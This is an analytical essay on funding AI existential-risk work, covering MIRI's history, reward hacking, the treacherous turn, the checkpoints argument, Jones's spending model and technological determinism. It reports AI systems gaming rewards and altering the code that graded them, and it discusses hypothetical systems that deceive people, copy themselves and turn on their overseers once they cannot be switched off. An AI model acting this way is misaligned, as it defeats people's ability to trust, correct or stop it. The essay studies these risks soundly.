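Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because the stakes were so high. He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had named. In it, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You don't believe the promise, but if you decide by multiplying the reward by the chance that the promise is true, the stranger can always name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

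Karnofsky had argued in 2011 that donors should not take such estimates literally. Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Before looking at a charity, a donor expects it to do roughly zero good per dollar, give or take one unit. Somebody then estimates the good at m units, with a typical error of s units. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the donor's new estimate should be

m ÷ (1 + s²)

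When an argument is mostly guesswork, its error may be as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 10 units then shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. Larger estimates therefore end up lower unless they come with better evidence. This result depends on the bell curve, however, which makes huge successes almost impossible from the start. A donor who thinks that a few charities do thousands of times more good than the rest should discount the estimate less.

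The institute's leaders also rejected the argument from a tiny chance. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that they expected to give positive reasons for putting the probability of the key scenarios at 1% or 10% or more. But even if AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that a particular donation prevents one will be small for almost any donation. That alone is no objection to donating, because many sensible precautions rarely make a difference. It does matter whether the donor has some evidence for their estimate of that chance or has merely declined to put it at zero.

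For a charity with no record of lowering the risk, much of that evidence has to come from the organisation itself. Karnofsky criticised the institute harshly, finding few impressive endorsements and few attempts to test the staff's abilities on anything measurable. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser read a draft and largely accepted the complaints about past competence. He later said the institute had tightened its financial controls. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about the cause to set money aside for future grants. He rejected the idea that they should support an organisation because it was the only one working on the problem.

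### Was it too early?

A theory developed too early may be irrelevant. When Scott Alexander published his five-step case for taking AI risk seriously, his readers compared early alignment research to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945. Turing might have advised people to lock up their punch cards to protect them from German spies, which would do little against modern hacking.

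Alexander replied on the blog Slate Star Codex (2015) that some problems, such as "wireheading", affect broad classes of minds, whatever their design. People with an electrode in certain reward centres of the brain may press the button that activates it thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. A machine that learns from rewards might likewise tamper with its reward instead of doing its job. Alexander remembered hearing of a program that was meant to evolve good computer code but instead evolved code that changed its own score.

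Researchers now use "reward hacking" for the wider problem of systems that score well in ways their designers did not intend, and have seen many cases of it. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that some of the newest had altered the code that timed or graded their work.

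Alexander's other examples have a mixed record. He worried that a machine making decisions by formal mathematics could fall for Pascal's mugging, but developers do not build today's leading systems around such mathematics. He also worried that a machine told to bring peace might kill everyone. He allowed that it might understand what people meant, but said the difficulty was making it want to do what they meant. Language models now understand most instructions well, but it is still unclear whether they reliably act on that understanding.

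So early thinkers could do better than the locked box. But foreseeing reward hacking did not prevent it, and engineers would have discovered it anyway because it makes their products worse. At most, the early work gave people a few more years to think about why the problem might get worse in more capable systems.

Alexander wanted to use those years mainly because he feared that methods of control would fail suddenly on strong systems, a failure the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Suppose a machine's goal is to cure cancer. As long as people can switch it off, its best option is to do medical research that they approve of. Once they can't, the best way to reach the same goal may be to kill everyone who could get cancer. Alexander compared this with heroin. Evolution gave animals no defence against the drug, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make it.

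Yudkowsky made the point with a statistical analogy at a 2013 meeting, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). If 1,000 draws from a barrel had all been safe, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel, but he considered a machine's first real-world action after 10,000 simulations a draw from a different barrel. Jacob Steinhardt, an adviser to Karnofsky, doubted that a policy with a good record would suddenly suggest something terrible, and thought that a system without some general robustness would not work well. He also questioned whether safety had to be part of a system from the start, because he thought developers could add it later with enough technical research.

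The treacherous turn is a good reason not to rely only on tests of weak systems. But it is also a problem for theorists, because they cannot test their theory on a superintelligence before they have to rely on it, which was Karnofsky's original complaint.

### Leaving it to progress, or to a later checkpoint

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people can expect to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence in the ordinary course of AI research. He distinguishes unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those that we can't. In 2015 the best electric car went 435 kilometres on one charge, but battery makers who wanted to reach 600 only had to continue what they were doing, and they have since reached it. By contrast, nobody has any idea how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar thinks that controlling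 superintelligence is like the battery problem. He says Bostrom shows that we could do little about a superintelligence that wanted us extinct, but not that progress in AI is likely to produce one.

Agar expects machines to become able to act independently only gradually. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could only name Christchurch, not plan a trip there. Agar thinks the first machines that form their own plans will be clumsy, so people will notice bad goals and correct them. If a system for cancer research decided to cause cancer, people would wonder why it had started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Agar also expects machines to keep one another in check as they improve, so delaying AI would delay the solution.

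AI agents did arrive in this gradual way, and developers have had many chances to correct them. The comparison with batteries is less convincing. An engineer can measure a car's range by driving it, but good behaviour under supervision does not show what a machine would do if nobody could stop it. Agar also assumed that programmers could rewrite the faulty lines of code, but a neural network has no such lines. Problems also get corrected only if somebody works on them. His argument counts against delaying AI but not against alignment research, and he himself says it is good that some people are concerned.

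Others argue that humanity can prevent a catastrophe because it will have further chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument and reconstructs it from remarks by several sceptics. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and co-authors point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for power and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could refuse to give it weapons. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn it off.

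Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after superintelligence exists are of little use, because such a system could earn money, deceive people, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. The decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did.

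That refusal is fair but limited evidence against the argument, because the companies did not think the systems of 2023 were about to kill anyone. They might respond differently to a clearer danger. The sceptics are wrong to infer that people will use a checkpoint because it exists. Still, anyone who makes this argument already accepts that people can change the odds. If the argument is right, more of the effort should go into helping governments recognise dangerous systems and act together, and perhaps less into theory.

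### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2015 Karnofsky believed that the danger was real and that he had misjudged why experts ignored the institute. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people in the field, he found that most were uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete rebuttal. He expected them to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, but it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky had drawn a distinction between tools and agents, but he saw no AI researcher use it against the book. He concluded that there was no established group of experts on the question.

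He also became less insistent on quick feedback. He and his colleagues had studied the history of philanthropy, including 100 claimed successes, and he was surprised how many had gone roughly as planned without the constant testing and adjustment he had thought essential.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, entered the field as a result. It had found in an early investigation that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each spent only about $1 million a year, although Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research on AI risks. In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the cause would be a major priority because of its great importance, its neglect and its "reasonable tractability".

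Karnofsky had learned that the experts had no hidden refutation, which made the danger more credible and showed how neglected it was. He had much less evidence that spending money would reduce the danger, so his reversal does not prove that the research works. He said it remained to be seen whether the preparations would look worthwhile.

Alexander's early 2022 *Practically-A-Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes AI safety as having grown from the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable, medium-sized field, with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. Drawing people into the subject was probably the institute's largest effect. It is hard to say how much of this growth would have happened anyway, since advances in AI were bound to worry some people. Some of the institute's influence may also have been harmful, because the same ideas inspired some of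 the founders of today's AI companies.

### Death with dignity, and the turn to a halt

The field's growth did not reassure Yudkowsky. MIRI later recalled that Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote in December 2020 that the new research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a post whose title was an April Fool's joke but whose pessimism was serious. Its premise, as *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises it, was that nobody had a plan for alignment that could plausibly work.

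This was the post that proposed counting progress in the logarithm of the odds of survival. With logarithms to base 2,

dignity gained = log₂(odds after ÷ odds before)

so each doubling of the odds earns one point. Suppose that the chance of survival is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. A project that doubles the odds raises the chance to just under 2% and earns one point. After six more doublings the odds are 128 to 99 and the chance of survival is about 56%. The last doubling added 17 percentage points and the first only one, but without the first the last would have started from lower odds.

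This measure is a sensible way to divide credit when each project multiplies the odds left by the others. A small group that raises the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 2% may then have done as much as the group that completes the work. The measure can mislead if the later projects never happen, because the first has then added only one percentage point. Yudkowsky also meant it to discourage wishful thinking. Someone who can work only with the hope of winning is tempted to assume that some doubtful plan will succeed, and so prepares for a world that probably isn't the real one.

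MIRI had once hoped to build a safe superintelligence, or to help somebody else do so. It changed its plan after the post, although the post itself was not a plan for the organisation. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and had relatively more hope that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI (2024) expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, stated the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI has since drafted a treaty for this purpose.

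MIRI's failure is some evidence that alignment is hard, and stronger evidence against trying to solve it mainly by theory, with a small staff, before the relevant machines exist. It is weaker evidence about researchers who can experiment on powerful models. Of the four routes, MIRI moved from alignment to a ban, where success depends on governments that a small group can only try to persuade. Outsiders still have little evidence for judging its chances. In a discussion of its fundraiser, MIRI (2025) told prospective donors that its past work was a poor guide to its new projects, because it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. The partial exception was its recent book, which at least showed that it could succeed at something new.

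## An economist's model: how much risk can money remove?

MIRI's donors had to judge one organisation on little evidence. A government setting a budget has to judge, also on little evidence, how far the whole risk would fall if it spent much more. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out what such spending would be worth.

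Jones at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but Covid-19 suggested a way to approach it. Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Jones takes this as evidence that societies will pay a lot to avoid death, though he does not say that 4% was the right amount. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19.

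US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is up to twenty years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5% of GDP a year. But this calculation assumes the money removes the whole 1% risk, and Jones built his model to drop that assumption.

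### The risk function

In the model, people face a single danger of extinction at the end of a period of T years. Until then they divide their income between consumption, which they enjoy now, and safety, which improves their chance of living out their lives. If each of N people spends x on safety, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | The risk if nobody spends anything | 1% |
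| φ | The mitigable share, meaning the part of the risk that effort could remove, however much people spend | 50% |
| ξ | The fraction of the mitigable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 |
| α | The effectiveness of each unit of spending, which follows from ξ and T | |

The first term is the risk that spending cannot reduce, which is 0.5% in the baseline. The second is the mitigable risk, which shrinks as spending grows. Spending one year's GDP halves the mitigable risk, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP halves what is left of it and lowers the total to 0.625%. Returns diminish because each additional year's GDP removes half of a smaller remainder.

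### From the trade-off to a rule

People should keep moving money from consumption to safety until the last dollar is worth the same in either use. In symbols,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from a little more safety spending, V is the value of the life that a survivor goes on to live, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Working out the slope of the risk function and rearranging gives

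e^(αNx) = αN × φδ₀ × βV ÷ u′(c)

This has no tidy solution, but two approximations make it easy to read. When spending is small, e^(αNx) is close to 1 + αNx, and consumption is nearly as high as it would be without any safety spending, so one can treat u′(c) as fixed. Jones also replaces αN, which is exactly −T × ln(1 − ξ), with the simpler ξT. The best share of income to spend, s, is then

s ≈ willingness to pay − 1 ÷ (ξT)

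Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of the mitigable risk. The second term is a deduction for the limited effectiveness of spending, and it is small if spending is very effective.

For the baseline, Jones takes a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live and values that life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. When the danger arrives in ten years, the same person will have 30 years left, worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting at 1% a year. The mitigable risk is half of 1%, so removing it is worth 0.5% of those 120 years, or 60% of a year's income. Subtracting the deduction of 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 20%, leaves 40% of GDP.

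The exact solution is 15.8%. The approximations fail because they assume spending is small, and 40% is not. The straight line 1 + αNx rises much more slowly than the true exponential curve, so the rule understates how fast returns diminish. Using the exponential curve and the exact value of αN, but still treating the benefit of an extra dollar of consumption as fixed, gives about 21%. The rest of the gap arises because that benefit grows as people give up more income. On Jones's assumptions about how consumption benefits people, those who give up 40% of their income value an extra dollar about 2.8 times as much as those who give up nothing. With a starting risk of 0.5%, the rule gives 10% and the exact solution is 8.3%, so the approximation works fairly well when the best level of spending is modest.

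### Varying the assumptions

Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending each year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Mitigable share of 20% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Mitigable share of 80% | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
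| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is lower when spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk than when it removes 50%, because people can buy most of the available safety cheaply and then stop. The size of the best budget therefore doesn't measure how tractable the risk is.

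Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, each with values drawn at random (a Monte Carlo exercise). The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years, with every value in a range equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. The average rose to 18.4% with a modest concern for future people, and to 20.7% with starting risks of up to 10%.

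In a third of the original runs the best spending was zero. This happens when even the first dollar does too little good, which is roughly when

ξT × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and people should spend a sixth of their income. If just one of the uncertain parameters φ, ξ and δ₀ is five times smaller, the left side falls to 0.6 and they should spend nothing.

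Each run calculates what people should spend if they knew φ, ξ and the other parameters. The average over the runs is also not a recommendation, because someone who has to choose one budget without knowing these values faces a different problem, which the simulations do not solve.

### Ten years' cost counted once

The annual figures have a more serious problem. In the baseline, people would be willing to pay a one-time total of 60% of a year's income to remove all of the mitigable risk. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs 158% of a year's income and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so it costs far more than it is worth.

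Jones's model uses inconsistent units. It measures the value of life in years of income but treats the income of the whole ten-year period as one unit, so it counts only one year of safety spending when people pay for ten. We can check this with his August 2025 slides, where Jones notes that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

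Spreading the willingness to pay over the T years, as Jones does in his opening sum about 5% of GDP, corrects the rule:

s ≈ (willingness to pay ÷ T) − 1 ÷ (ξT)

For the baseline this is 6% minus 20%, which is negative, so the best spending is zero. By a rough calculation with Jones's ranges, the best spending would also be zero in more than three-quarters of the simulations, or in about half if the starting risk can be as high as 10%.

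Large budgets can still be reasonable after the correction, but justifying them takes a higher starting risk. In the exact equation, the starting risk and the value of life appear only as a product, so when T is ten years, a risk ten times larger cancels the error. Spending 15.8% of GDP is then optimal for a starting risk of 10%, and 8.3% is optimal for a risk of 5%. Many experts give risk estimates in that range. The claim that a 1% risk is enough does not hold, at least if money reduces risk only as well as the baseline assumes.

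### What tractability is worth

Jones assumed wide ranges for φ and ξ rather than measuring them, and his choice of ranges affects the results. If every value of ξ from 0% to 99% is equally likely, there is about a 1% chance that spending a year's GDP would remove less than 1% of the mitigable risk. Someone who suspects that money can do almost nothing about superintelligence would put more weight on low values of ξ. The model also assumes that more spending never raises the risk. Because tractability is an input, the model can show how much a given degree of it is worth, but not how tractable the problem is.

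Spending $1 billion would cost each of the roughly 340 million Americans about $3. If a life is valued at $10 million, $3 is a fair price for lowering one's chance of death by about one in 3.4 million. If the $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction by more than that, it is worth spending for the sake of living Americans alone. If foreigners or future generations also count, an even smaller reduction would justify the spending.

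In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers then at Oxford, assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction over the next century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, about 34 times the bar.

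Jones's baseline implies a much smaller effect. US GDP is about $31 trillion, and on his risk function the first $1 billion lowers a 1% risk by only about one in nine million, less than half the reduction that would make the spending worthwhile. As a proportion of the risk, that is about 0.001%, roughly 900 times smaller than the 1% that $1 billion removes on Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

Part of the difference comes from the shape of Jones's curve. He asks what a year's GDP would achieve and assumes that the first billion is hardly more effective than the ten-thousandth. In most fields, people do the cheapest and most useful things first. If AI safety is like that, early money does far more good than his function implies, and returns fall much faster. A contributor to *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubts that AI safety follows this pattern. The field does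 not yet have an agreed set of methods, so there may be no easy gains, and it is unclear whether the work so far, apart from recruiting people, has done more good than harm.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate has no firmer basis. They say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. *Against longtermism*, a critical essay, quotes an earlier draft of their paper in which they only supposed the 0.001% reduction for the sake of the example, and it fairly italicizes the word "suppose". Their 0.1% figure for the risk is deliberately cautious, since the surveys they cite put it at 1% to 10%. But that does not make the 0.001% reduction cautious, and the dispute is about how much risk money can remove.

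They also stress that their argument depends on the problem being neglected. When they wrote, the only large foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it, and they were unsure whether their conclusion would hold in a world that already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects. Funders have since given away more than the $1 billion in their example, but nobody knows whether that money averted 1% of the catastrophes, or any of them.

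### If later centuries stay dangerous

Greaves and MacAskill then multiply their one in 100,000 by the number of people who might live if humanity survives. With their lowest estimate of that number, 100 trillion, spending $100 on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. With their main estimate, it does as much good as saving a trillion. Spending $100 on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives.

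The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that the more dangerous one thinks the world is, the less such a future should count. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity will probably not last much longer than that. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries.

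Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v ÷ r, which is this century plus everything expected afterwards. The gain is

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because the starting level of risk cancels out. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains only one century, since the same risk returns in the next.

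Reducing risk is worth more if the value of each century grows over time, but the gain is still much smaller when risk is high. If a century's value rises with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%.

Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile a high risk now with an enormous value for reducing it is to assume a "time of perils", in which the danger is high for a while and then falls to almost nothing. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils.

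| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Suppose someone has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive. They should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time.

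Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short time of perils followed by great safety. One argument for it, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend ever more on survival. Thorstad answers that the largest dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that spending on safety can create new dangers, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Countries also prefer to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone.

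He sets aside, in a footnote, the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply, makes this its main point. The risk of nuclear war recurs every year for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence is more like a one-time risk. It may kill everyone, but if it doesn't, people may not face that danger again, and a benevolent superintelligence might suppress the other dangers too. The reply's writer gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the writer answered that the figure was a subjective judgement.

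Even a subjective 10% probability that the peril is short makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, and a 90% chance that the peril lasts fifty centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then has an expected gain of about 16 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Thorstad's model shows that the enormous totals depend on the possibility of a short peril followed by very low risk, but it doesn't show that this possibility is remote enough to ignore.

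His objection hardly affects Jones, whose baseline gives future generations no weight. If living people faced a 1% risk every decade instead of once, a survivor's expected 30 years of remaining life would shrink by about four months.

Even if we count only one century of human life, whether AI safety is a good use of money depends on how much risk the money removes. Greaves and MacAskill's most modest scenario takes a century of human life to be 10 billion lives. If $1 billion removes 1% of this century's risk, it saves 1% of those lives in expectation, or 10 lives per $100, which is 400 times as many as malaria nets save. If it removes only the 0.001% that Jones's baseline implies, it saves about 0.01 lives per $100, and malaria nets save about twice as many.

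### What people spend now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven private funders whose expected giving in 2026 totals about $1.8 billion, more than three times the total for 2025, although it counts some of the money twice. Governments also fund research, and *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that their funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. AI companies have their own safety teams.

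Even if all this came to $5 billion a year, it would be less than 0.02% of US GDP. Jones told an interviewer that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and Gilson (2026) gives his minimum as 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In his slides, Jones suggests $100 billion as an easily justified figure.

The error in the annual figures weakens the model's support for such sums, but there may be a case for them even without the model. To be worth its cost to living Americans, $100 billion would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 34,000. If the risk is 5%, that means removing about 0.06% of it. This is such a small reduction that only someone very pessimistic about how far money can reduce the risk could be sure that $100 billion, spent well, would not achieve it. It may be less certain that anyone could spend that much well.

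At present the funders can't easily spend what they have. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal by one of its staff, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when a post stays empty the money usually sits in an account. One reader found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some groups with unmet needs were waiting to be assessed, while others could do some good with more money but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. This suggests that hiring would clear part of the bottleneck, but also that returns are already falling.

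The workforce is small too. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people, which covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, employs three or four times as many. If 3,000 people work on the major risks from AI, Jones's $310 billion would be about $100 million a year for each person. Funders can train and attract more people and buy them computing power, but not all at once. Since the danger may be ten years away, the speed at which the field can grow may matter as much as the amount people are willing to pay.

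Donors have at least created organisations that would not otherwise exist. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this was clearly true of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Berger has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because few customers would have paid for such work when Redwood began. OpenAI called in Redwood after its own AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, which is evidence that money can build the capacity to investigate an accident. Jones had to assume how much that capacity lowers the risk from superintelligence.

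Instead of spending 1% of GDP on research, people could give it up by doing less, which is mostly how Americans lost their 4% during the pandemic. Jones suggests that they could slow AI development down, or concentrate on narrow systems such as those for medical research, and accept the lost growth. That would need few grantmakers, but the race between AI companies would make it difficult. Jones described this race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best for itself by pressing ahead, but all end up worse off.

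## "The future of AI is already written": the argument that technology cannot be steered

Jones's suggestions of slowing AI down or building only narrow systems assume that people can choose how the technology develops. The founders of Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy, think people can't. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

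The claim that technology cannot be steered is a form of technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and economic incentives fix the course of technology, whatever people choose.

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Societies therefore develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.
2. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent it fail.
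3. AI that does whole jobs by itself will offer such advantages, and will outcompete AI that only assists people.
4. So somebody will automate all work, and the only choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.
5. Full automation will do far more good than harm, for instance by producing medical cures that lengthen billions of lives.
6. So people should hasten it.

The third step relies on an example about cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

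The essay is about jobs and doesn't discuss extinction or loss of control. But machines that could do every job could also do AI research, which is one route to superintelligence. If nobody can prevent such machines, a lasting ban on superintelligence looks hopeless too.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. The founders gain if talented people believe that automation is inevitable, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully but not to think it false. One of their critics, Luke Drago, also runs a company that builds the kind of AI Drago recommends.

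### What independent inventions show

Barnett and colleagues support the first step mainly with cases where inventors reached the same idea separately. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took almost identical telephone designs to the patent office. Whole societies have also developed similar institutions and technologies separately. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

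Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* also cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams invented nearly all of them at about the same time. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), suggests that inventors arrive at the same ideas because they face the same problems and use the same materials and techniques.

However, a list of famous coincidences can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy collects studies that try to count both kinds. Roughly 2% to 3% of scientific papers, and only about 0.02% of US patent applications, describe something that somebody else discovered at about the same time. Important ideas attract more competition. In research on the shapes of proteins, the most popular group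 of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else makes the discovery is p each year, the chance that nobody has made it after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an idea has a 2% to 3% chance of being discovered each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that no one will have found it after 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, which Clancy supposes for an important idea, that falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge would grow much the same way without any particular discoverer, but that its branches and twigs would not.

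Advanced AI surely belongs to the trunk, since thousands of able people are trying to build it. A particular safety method may be more like a twig. If hardly anyone else is looking for it, whoever finds it may bring it forward by decades, whereas a company that releases a model shortly before its rivals brings it forward by only a few months. This would not apply to a safety method that also improves products, because somebody would soon find it anyway.

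Communities that lose touch also develop in different directions. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed some subfields much further than the Americans did. After contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard learned that the Soviets had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago adds cases of societies that ignored a technology they could have used. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Incas used llamas to carry loads but never to pull them. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. These cases are good evidence against the claim that invention quickly follows once the ingredients exist. But they are weaker evidence about AI, because today's developers watch one another closely and a company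 that ignored a profitable technique would soon lose customers to competitors that used it.

### Arrival, date, form and safeguards

The claim that the future of AI is "already written" could mean only that full automation is certain to arrive, or it could mean that its date, form and safeguards are fixed too. The evidence is much stronger for some of these four claims than for others.

| What is supposedly fixed | Evidence that it is fixed | Why it matters to the risk |
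|---|---|---|
| Whether it arrives | Fairly good for technologies with large, quick advantages | A permanent ban is possible only if people can prevent it |
| When it arrives | Weak, and the founders accept that delay may be possible | It determines how long people have to prepare |
| What form it takes | Mixed, since inventors often share the main idea but not the details | It affects what goals the systems have and how well people can inspect them |
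| What safeguards it has | None in the essay | They affect whether people can detect and disable dangerous systems |

The founders can believe an outcome is inevitable and still try to hasten it without contradicting themselves, but they must then assume that human choices affect when it happens. Drago compares them to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to help bring it about.

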